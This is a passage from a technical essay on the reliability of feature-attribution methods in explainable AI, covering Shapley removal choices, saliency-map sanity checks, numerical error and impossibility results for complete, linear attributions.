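Intervening on a model is easy if it is fixed, deterministic and open to queries, because anyone can change the inputs and run it again. But Jack may be asking about his body, not the model. His heart rate may only be a sign of a hidden biological process, and it may be impossible for a patient to have a lower heart rate with everything else in the file unchanged.

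### A feature and its copy

The choice between marginal and conditional removal turns on this difference between the model and the world. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁ and both have a mean of zero. Suppose both equal 2. To calculate Shapley values, we need the expected output for each set of features that we keep:

| Features kept | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
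|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two kinds of removal differ only when we keep x₂ alone. Marginal removal replaces x₁ with random values that average zero, so x₂ adds nothing whenever it joins, and the scores are (2, 0). Conditional removal sets x₁ to 2, the value implied by x₂, so x₂ adds 2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. The scores are then (1, 1), which gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses.

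Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that conditional removal is a mistake. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number fed into the program. In the world, x₁ and x₂ always match, but a user can type in any pair, and changing the second number never changes the output. Marginal removal measures the effect of setting the inputs this way, and it requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer. They therefore criticise researchers such as Aas and colleagues, who had tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

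The main objection to marginal removal, from Frye and colleagues, is that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as x₁ = −1 with x₂ = 2. This is harmless when f = x₁, but a more complicated model may behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike any in its training data. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and colleagues, who deliberately built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so that the attributions looked fair.

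Kumar and colleagues criticise SHAP both with and without conditional information and call the choice a "catch-22", although Watson lists them among the critics who want it to use conditional information. Conditional removal requires a model of how the features depend on one another, and its scores depend on which features are listed. If we leave x₂ off the list in the example, the score of x₁ rises from 1 to 2, although the model never used x₂. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could get different results for this reason.

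### Does the dispute dissolve?

According to Watson, the two sides of the dispute are asking different questions, so they do not conflict. Marginal removal suits questions about the model, such as whether it used Jack's race to reach the diagnosis. Conditional removal suits questions about the system the model describes, such as which biological facts account for Jack's disease.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, had already defended a similar division with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then reset up to ten of each applicant's highest-scoring features to their averages. Choosing the features by marginal scores lowered the predicted risk much more than choosing them by conditional scores. This result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score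 equals the change in output from resetting it to its average.

The second experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking because it also gave credit to genes that the regression had dropped. This helps a biologist choose which genes to test next. But changing the model had a similar effect. An elastic net, a regression that keeps more of the correlated genes, spread the credit among them and made the marginal scores more useful.

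Conditional values measure how much learning a feature's value tells us about the model's prediction, but neither experiment shows that they identify causes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) calculates what the scores would be if absent features responded to real interventions on the features kept. These causal values equal the marginal ones if the features are correlated because of a common cause, and the conditional ones if each feature influences the other. For example, if a common cause makes x₂ match x₁, changing x₂ in the world would not change x₁, so the causal value of x₂ would be zero, not half. If the model predicts badly, conditional values may also reveal little about the system it describes.

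Watson is therefore right that marginal and conditional values can both be correct, but answering a causal question about the world requires causal assumptions that neither formula contains. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between them as "a source of controversy".

### How many kinds of explanation?

Watson's argument is one version of pluralism, the view that there are several legitimate kinds of explanation. In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) distinguishes four kinds: those that expose a model's inner mechanisms, those that make an output understandable, those that give stable generalisations about the model's behaviour, and those that justify its use in a social setting. Building on Woodward, Yao judges each kind by the interventions it makes possible. A developer repairing a model and an official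 deciding whether to use it therefore need different explanations, though each explanation can still fail at its own task.

Räz accepts pluralism but worries that it could make explanation trivial. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this objection to van Fraassen. If context determines what counts as an answer, almost any fact could explain almost anything. Räz replies that the question limits which answers are acceptable. For example, if a rejected applicant asks which similar applications would have succeeded, only facts about the model's decision boundary can answer the question. Räz hopes there is a limited set of reasonable questions, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, but concedes that nobody has identified them yet.

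In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) sort explanation methods into paradigms with different assumptions about whether explanations exist and how people can know them. They class the plain gradient as "logical positivist" and SHAP as "contemporary realist". They class Integrated Gradients as "postmodern" because it explains an input only in relation to a baseline. They write that comparing or validating methods across paradigms "may be difficult or meaningless".

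It is hard to accept that attribution methods with exact definitions can't be compared. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients gave the same scores for the fraud model, which would be a strange coincidence if the two methods weren't comparable. Using a baseline also doesn't make an explanation less factual, because the difference between two outputs of a model is as much a fact as either output.

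### When explanations conflict

If methods that disagree were always answering different questions, no two explanations could conflict. In *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, Jansson (2014) uses a dispute in physics to show why this would be a problem. Leibniz denied that Newton's law of gravitation explained the motions of the planets, because it seemed to let bodies act on each other across empty space. Newton admitted that he didn't know the cause of gravity, but maintained that the law explained the motions anyway. They disagreed about whether one theory explained the same motions, not about whether to look for a law or a mechanism.

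Jansson argues that a theory of explanation should help us understand such disputes, and perhaps settle them. Causal theories do this poorly because they make Newton's position incoherent. Accepting explanations from laws as another legitimate kind is an easy repair, but Jansson shows that this "simple ecumenism" makes it harder to reject bad explanations. For example, we can use the law of gravitation to calculate the sun's mass from a planet's motion, but that motion doesn't explain why the sun has that mass. A causal theory can reject this as an explanation because the motion doesn't cause the mass. If laws can also explain by themselves, a causal theorist can say only that the calculation isn't a causal explanation.

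The different-questions view carries the same risk. Someone who accepts every attribution as the answer to its own question can't call a brightness map a bad explanation of the model and can say only that it isn't an occlusion map.

Attributions do conflict when they give different answers to the same question. The original TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models made of decision trees, is meant to estimate conditional Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues point out that it can't credit a feature that the trees don't use, because the trees contain no information about that feature. For a tree that reproduces f = x₁, it would give x₂ a score of 0, which is an error by the method's own standard because the correct conditional value is half the total.

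KernelSHAP also gives x₂ a score of 0. That score is wrong if the calculation is meant to approximate conditional values, as Lundberg and Lee presented it, but exactly right if the target is marginal values, as Janzing and colleagues think it should be. An analyst who chooses the target after seeing the scores can justify almost any result.

### A test for the question

Cases like these suggest that a question about an attribution is well posed if it meets three conditions:

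- People can state it without naming the method.
- Its answer is true or false of the model, or of the part of the world that the model describes.
- The method could get it wrong.

The question "By how much would the score fall if this transaction lacked the first warning sign?" passes because anyone can check the answer by running the model, and faulty software could return the wrong number. "How much does Integrated Gradients assign to this pixel?" fails because it names the method, and "How bright is this pixel?" fails because the answer depends only on the photograph. The third condition stops people from defining importance as whatever their preferred method returns.

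Conditional Shapley values also pass the test. Suppose someone learns the features one at a time in a random order. The question is how much, on average, learning a given feature changes the prediction they should expect. TreeSHAP can compute this incorrectly, as the copied-feature example shows. Passing the test doesn't establish that anyone needs the answer.

A well-posed question can also come from outside the methods. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible rule for the prediction. Such a rule is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, but would no longer do so if any value were dropped. Suppose the bank flags every transaction that scores at least 1. Either of the first two warning signs guarantees a flag, so both are relevant. Feature 3 adds only 0.3 and belongs to no irreducible rule.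 An analyst who used the occlusion list to explain the flag would name feature 3, the only irrelevant feature, even though every number on the list correctly describes the score.

Exact Shapley values can also give the wrong answer to this question, even when they explain the decision rather than the score. The paper proves that they can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant feature can have a value of exactly zero. Both papers conclude that Shapley values can mislead decision makers. A defender can fairly reply that Shapley values never measured relevance in this sense, but anyone who accepts that reply can't use them to decide which features were relevant.

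### Strict about answers

Watson allows several questions but holds the answers to a much higher standard than most methods meet. The standard comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that we have evidence for a claim only if it has survived a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. Such a test must have low, known rates of accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. Watson complains that the most popular explanation software doesn't test the causal effects it infers or report how uncertain they are.

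The omission matters most when the model is strongly curved near the input. Watson reproduces an example in which a linear approximation gives the same feature a positive, negative or zero weight depending on the width of the neighbourhood. Correlated features cause a related problem, because the data may not show which of them is responsible for the prediction. Watson recommends reporting standard errors and how the weights change with the width, and abandoning the linear explanation if the weights change too much. A few methods already do something similar. For example, LIME's creators later developed anchors, if-then rules that must reach a minimum precision near the input.

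Merrick and Taly show how large the errors can be in ordinary use. They used marginal removal to explain a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. With 100 randomly chosen reference inputs, the most that KernelSHAP's official software accepted without a warning, the hour of day had a score of −10. The 95% confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so the sample couldn't establish whether the hour had raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test set, the score was 3 and the interval ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

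Even that more precise score could mislead, because it is an average over all the reference inputs, and large positive and negative scores had cancelled out. When Merrick and Taly compared the prediction with one reference at a time, the hour had the largest score in absolute value in more than 60% of the comparisons. A confidence interval can show that an average is precise, but someone asking why rentals were higher than at 3 a.m. needs a comparison with inputs from 3 a.m.

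## When an attribution is simply wrong

Merrick and Taly's wide confidence intervals came from running a sound method on too few samples, and more samples narrowed them. Other methods would misrepresent the model even with unlimited computing, because their rules lose information about the prediction as they work backward from the output to the input. Both problems support the hidden-error view, and a user can't solve either by choosing a different question.

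The best-known example of a faulty rule is guided backpropagation. To find a gradient, a computer works backwards from the network's output, layer by layer, to the input. Guided backpropagation does the same but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. DeconvNet, an earlier method from Zeiler and Fergus, also discards negative values on the way back, but ignores which units were active when the network made its prediction. On photographs, both methods produce much cleaner heatmaps than the gradient. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists this high resolution as their main strength.

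### Two randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. In their parameter test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, step by step from the output layer towards the input, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others intact.

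The label test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels. If a heatmap of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on random diagnoses, it couldn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

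They compared heatmaps using Spearman's rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores. They also compared the directions of edges and used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. When they compared gradient heatmaps with random noise, each measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

The gradient passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed the parameter test, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods' heatmaps together. Their heatmaps did not change however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave almost indistinguishable heatmaps whether the network was trained or completely random. In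 the label test, guided backpropagation's heatmaps did change, but they still highlighted most of the digit in the image.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the heatmaps after several steps of randomisation, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already explained this discrepancy in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero whatever the network does, and so many shared zeros push the correlation of the unsigned scores close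 to 1. Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation to about 0.4, which is also what you get by multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. Keeping the signs lowered it to 0. The scores did depend on the network, but a viewer couldn't see this in a heatmap without signs.

The result for guided backpropagation also needs a correction. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the method's heatmaps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own run, the heatmap stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. They therefore support the narrower claim that guided backpropagation ignores the last layer, which is still serious because that layer produces the class scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, still makes the broader claim that the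 method is independent of the model's parameters.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain where the clean pictures come from. Take a network with one layer of random filters, each covering a small patch of the image, followed by a layer of random weights that produces the class scores. A filter w responds to a patch y if w·y is positive. To explain a class, the computer adds up the filters that responded to each patch:

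score for the patch = Σᵢ h(Vᵢ) · wᵢ, over all filters with wᵢ·y > 0

Here Vᵢ is the weight that connects filter i at this patch to the class. For the gradient, h(V) is V. For guided backpropagation, h(V) is V if V is positive and zero otherwise.

The filters that respond to a patch tend to resemble it, so their average does too. In the gradient, about half of these filters have a positive weight and half a negative one, so they cancel out and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the remaining filters add up to a picture of the patch, and together the patches reproduce the photograph. Nie and colleagues prove that with enough filters the heatmap approximates the input image, whichever class the user wants to explain. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

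In this small network, DeconvNet produces only noise because it includes filters that didn't respond. Many real networks also use max-pooling, which passes on only the largest response in each region. This restores the information about which filters responded, so DeconvNet redraws the image too. Sarpong and Commey credit Adebayo and colleagues with showing that DeconvNet fails the parameter test, but that team didn't test DeconvNet. The evidence comes from Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues.

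Training makes the heatmaps more convincing because trained filters respond to edges and other patterns. Guided backpropagation reproduces those parts of the photograph and leaves out plain background, so it appears to have picked out the object. But the parts it reproduces hardly depend on the class. When Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that a trained network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat, the gradient heatmap changed greatly but the guided backpropagation heatmap stayed almost the same. The proof covers only random weights, so for trained networks the argument depends on experiments like this one and on the pattern of weights in one network, VGG-16.

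### How relevance rules lose the last layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and related methods start with the score of a class and pass it back through the network as "relevance". One popular rule divides each unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions, leaving out the negative ones. Sixt and colleagues show that this gradually erases the differences between the attributions for different classes.

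Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
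| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

Each layer shrinks the gap between the explanations to 30% of its size. In a real network the shares differ from layer to layer, but the gap still shrinks. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix. A rank-one matrix maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector, so the last layers can change only the overall strength of the heatmap or flip its sign.

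Negative entries can prevent this. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. It was the only modified rule in the study that kept the information from later layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT lost the information too.

They also compared each method's heatmap for the correct class with its heatmap for a randomly chosen class, using 200 photographs. The SSIM between the two heatmaps was very close to 1 for the methods that lose information, and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. This is stronger evidence than the randomisation test because it leaves the trained network unchanged.

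The criticism applies only to some LRP rules. The basic version is the same as gradient times input in common ReLU networks, and it doesn't lose the information. Some users apply the basic version to the final layers and a modified rule to the rest. On VGG-16, changing the class with this combination brightened or dimmed whole regions of the heatmap but didn't change the details within them.

### What the critics changed

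Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of the parameter test depend on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one could both respond to it, and similar heatmaps would then be correct. So they built tasks in which they knew which part of the image determined the label. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed the test as clearly as the gradient did.

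The evidence consists of example heatmaps without similarity scores, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. It doesn't contradict the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which the trained filters determine which patches get through. Yona and Greenfeld compared heatmaps from different networks, but not heatmaps for different classes from the same network, so they don't address the problem of near-identical heatmaps for different classes.

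A verdict based on photographs may also not apply to text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the step where Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between input and baseline. On photographs, this nearly halved the similarity between heatmaps from before and after randomisation. On text, the scores changed as soon as the last layer was randomised, with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and summing the scores of those numbers into one score per word cancels most of the pattern that comes from the input.

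Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Similarity measures such as SSIM are close to zero for unrelated noise, so a method with noisy heatmaps looks very sensitive to the model. Randomising from the top also leaves the early layers intact, and strongly active units there tend to dominate the output whatever the weights above them. They prove that if one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. In one network with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomising a layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so an accurate heatmap should have stayed similar too.

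Binder and colleagues also covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches. The regions found by guided backpropagation and several LRP variants mattered more to the prediction than those found by the gradient or Integrated Gradients. The objection about classes still applies to guided backpropagation. Most of these photographs show a single object, so a heatmap of its outline could do well on this test for the predicted class even if it were the same for every other class.

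Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. One version averages the heatmaps over 50 noisy copies of the input and randomises the layers from the bottom up. The averaging reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the differences.

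Their other version compares the complexity of the two heatmaps instead of their similarity. It calculates (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), where ξ measures complexity, e is the heatmap for the trained network and ê is the heatmap for a fully random one. A good method should have a positive score. No method was consistently best. But a positive score may not always indicate a good method. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation reproduces more of the photograph for a random network than for a trained one, so its heatmap could become more complex without containing any information about the class.

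The critics accept that a heatmap can't explain a model's behaviour if it stays the same when that behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check for an effect of randomisation, and Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method that is independent of the model to explain it. But the criticisms rule out ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change, or taking a pass to show that a method is right. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Researchers still sometimes read more into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its heatmaps show what the model sees, although random noise would also have low similarity.

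### Sound methods, wrong numbers

A method with a clear definition can still return the wrong scores. Integrated Gradients, for example, needs enough points on the line from the baseline to the input. Sarpong and Commey use the one-feature model f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with x = 1 and a baseline of 0. The exact score is 0.993, but most of the rise in output happens near the baseline. If software divides the line into equal steps and uses the gradient at the end of each, it gets:

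| Steps | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.578 |
| 20 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 0.969 |

Using the gradient at the middle of each step instead gives 0.991 with only 20 steps. A completeness check easily detects this error, but it misses errors that cancel out, such as credit shifted from one feature to another.

The estimate also gets worse if the gradient changes erratically along the line. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think this happened when they randomised the weights of their image network, so part of the change in a heatmap during a randomisation test may be numerical error. They suggest using more steps or replacing the ReLUs with smoother units. Using more steps is safer, because replacing the units changes the model the user wanted to explain.

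Shapley values have a similar problem, because software usually can't try every order in which the features could join. In the fraud model, the first two warning signs each have an exact score of 0.5, since whichever joins first gets the full point. If the software averages over ten random orders, the two signs get equal scores in only about 25% of runs. In the rest, one looks more important than the other, even though they are interchangeable, and in about 11% of all runs one of them ranks below feature 3. With 100 orders, one of them ranks below feature 3 less than once in 10,000 runs. Two analysts with the same method, model and settings can therefore disagree only because they used different random seeds. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the seeds, the number of samples and the variance of the estimates.

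Software faults are harder to notice because taking more samples doesn't remove them. Sixt and colleagues found the bug in the guided backpropagation results when they got different heatmaps and looked for the reason. One precaution is to run the software on a model small enough to work out by hand, like the fraud model.

### Telling an error from a difference in specification

The four-step procedure from Sarpong and Commey can separate most of these errors from differences in specification. Suppose an analyst uses Shapley values to explain the fraud score relative to a transaction with no warning signs, and correctly reports (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). Four colleagues report something else:

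1. *Check the output and the features.* One colleague reports (0.5, 0.5, 0). These scores explain the bank's decision to flag any transaction that scores at least 1, and feature 3 has no effect on that decision.
2. *Compare removal choices and baselines.* Another reports (0, 0, 0.3), which is correct relative to a transaction that already shows the first sign.
3. *Measure the approximation error.* A third reports (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) from ten random orders. A run with thousands of orders moves the first two scores close to 0.5.
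4. *Report any disagreement that remains.* The last reports (1, 1, 0.3), and more samples make no difference. The scores add up to 2.3 instead of 1.3, so the software is at fault.

The procedure works well for methods with a precise definition. Guided backpropagation has no baseline or removal choice, so there is nothing to compare in the second step. It also involves no sampling, so the third step doesn't help. Users should therefore first check that a heatmap changes when they explain a different class or randomise the last layer. Sarpong and Commey include a randomisation test in their reporting checklist, but not in this procedure.

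### Could the heatmap answer another question?

Sarpong and Commey also write that in each failure, the attribution method "is asked a question it was not designed to answer". This fairly describes a gradient that misses a saturated feature, but to defend guided backpropagation the same way, one would still have to name a question that it answers correctly.

"What does this photograph look like?" isn't a well-posed question because the answer doesn't depend on the model. A better candidate is "Which parts of this photograph get through the network's early filters?", which is well posed and may have a useful answer. Sixt and colleagues suggest that ignoring the later layers may not matter much for brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, because small local features predict the disease and the whole brain is affected. Adebayo and colleagues allow that a heatmap that doesn't depend on the learned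 weights may contain useful information about the network's architecture.

This defence gives up the claim that the heatmap explains the prediction. The software lets a user select "cat" and returns a heatmap for "cat", so the user has no reason to suspect that "dog" would have produced nearly the same one. Finding a suitable question only after the method has failed at its original purpose doesn't make the earlier explanations correct.

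People who hold the different-questions view don't have to defend every method. Han and colleagues, for example, exclude guided backpropagation from their framework. Sarpong and Commey compare methods on nine mathematical properties, including completeness, and find that neither guided backpropagation nor DeconvNet fully satisfies any of them. If guided backpropagation and the gradient disagree about why a network chose "cat" over "dog", and guided backpropagation produces the same heatmap for both classes, the user should discard that heatmap.

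## Whether well-defined attributions answer the questions users have

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values avoid guided backpropagation's problem because their definitions are exact and, with enough computing, they return the scores as defined. On the limited-information view, users can still fail to learn what they want to know from these scores, and a single-feature model is enough to show how.

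Suppose a bank rates loan applicants with a model f that takes one number, x, and returns 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. An applicant with x = 1 wants to know whether to raise x or lower it. Every complete method with a baseline of 0 gives the feature a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1, because no other feature can take a share of the difference. Three models that fit this description behave very differently near x = 1:

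| Model | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Complete score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − x² | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | −1 |

The applicant should raise x if the model is x, leave it alone if the model is 2x − x², and lower it if the model is 3x − 2x². They can't work out which of these to do from a score of 1.

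Two models can also behave identically near the applicant but get different scores. The model |x − 0.5| + 0.5 returns x whenever x is at least 0.5, but returns 1 at x = 0, so its complete score is 0. An applicant who concluded from this score that x doesn't matter would be wrong, since raising x raises the output by the same amount.

### The theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends this problem to models with any number of features. Its theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), it gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

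Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with marginal removal have both properties. For a model that is a sum of this kind, these properties require the score of each feature j to equal f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j over the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user picks a feature, an interval extending δ on each side of its current value, and two hypotheses about how the model behaves in that interval. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user then uses the attribution scores to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

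Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. The theorem states that no rule for reading the scores of a complete and linear method can beat this trade-off:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the interval, and a single such example in the training data is enough. It also assumes that the model class is rich enough to include functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this second condition.

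The proof uses the same construction as the one-feature example. Let x = 1, let the interval run from 0.8 to 1.2, and let the baseline be 0. Inside the interval, a rising model returns x and a falling model returns 2 − x, so both return 1 for the applicant. Outside the interval, we can extend each model with a straight line to any value at x = 0. If both lines reach 0 there, both models get a score of 1. If both reach 6, both get −5. So for any score, there is a rising model and a falling model that both get it. A user who rejects "rising" with probability p when they see that score does so for both models, so their specificity is at most 1 − p and their sensitivity at most p. Adding features doesn't help, because the models in the proof need not depend on them.

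The no free lunch theorem of Han and colleagues guarantees only that a failure occurs in some neighbourhood, but here the failure occurs in the interval the user asked about.

The distant baseline contributes as much to the problem as completeness does. Occlusion isn't complete, but for a model that depends on one feature it returns the same number as the complete methods, so it fails on the same pairs of models. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which uses no baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether the output responds to a small enough change, while complete and linear methods do no better than guessing however small the change. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the model curves, since a gradient of zero doesn't rule out a steep rise just beyond x.

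Some newer methods also fall outside the theorem. Matryoshka attribution, for example, scores parts of a language model, and only the differences between its scores matter. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) proves that the method is neither complete nor linear. That removes one obstacle but doesn't show that users can infer the model's behaviour from the method's scores.

Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case measures, so the models for which a user draws the wrong conclusion might be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate an average for a very simple class of models, the curves ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at x = 1 against a baseline with a mean of 0 and a variance between 0.5 and 1. A complete and linear score then differs in sign from the slope at least 28% of the time. For instance, if a = 1 and the baseline is an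 equal mix of −0.8 and 0.8, the slope is 1 but the score is −0.64.

### Recourse and spurious features

Two common uses of attributions depend on answering this kind of local question. Recourse is advice on how to change a decision, so the user needs to know whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more. People looking for spurious features want to know whether the output responds at all to something the model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem applies to both uses, so a positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

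Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew such a conclusion. In it, Liu and colleagues inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival result. The theorem doesn't directly refute this inference, because it is about features that vary continuously, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But the inference is unsafe for on/off features too. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two criteria applies and 0 otherwise. When both apply, each has a Shapley value of 0 relative to a trial with neither, yet dropping either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

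### Eight datasets

The theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces such models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were sets of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. This gave them the right answers on recourse and spurious features, which they compared with the answers a user would get from the attribution scores.

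SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but in many cases they did no better than guessing. On images, every method was close to guessing. The version of LIME in these experiments adds random noise to the input, so its good results don't apply to the version that switches features off.

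These results fit the theorem, but part of the failure on recourse has a simpler cause. The experimenters took a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output, as some published work does. This rule can fail even for a linear model. If each year in a job adds 2 points to a credit rating and the average applicant has worked for 5 years, the Shapley value for an applicant with 3 years is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, although staying longer would raise the rating. If the baseline is instead the lowest value in the data, the difference in brackets can't be negative, so the sign is always right for a linear model. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline than with the average.

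An analyst who knows the baseline could divide −4 by −2 and recover the correct slope of 2. The theorem covers this analyst, because it applies to every rule for reading the scores, but the experiments don't test how well this works. The image results are also hard to interpret, because changing one pixel has little effect on most networks. When the experimenters tried smaller changes, the effect on the output was sometimes too small for the computer to register.

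### Running the model instead

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the feature and running the model. The user tries random values in the range of interest and concludes that the feature matters if any of them changes the output enough. The method needs a limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise it could miss an effect that occurs only between two tested values.

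Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of 0.01 from increases of up to 0.05. If the effect reaches 0.01 at some point, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch of at least 0.01, a fifth of the range, because it can't change any faster. Each random trial therefore has at least a one in five chance of finding a difference, so 11 trials miss the effect less than 9% of the time, and they never find an effect when the feature has none.

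Changing several features together takes far more runs of the model, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of such effects. The KernelSHAP explanations in their experiments could require even more, up to 50,000 runs, because they combined 100 background examples with 500 sets of features.

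### What one explanation can rule out

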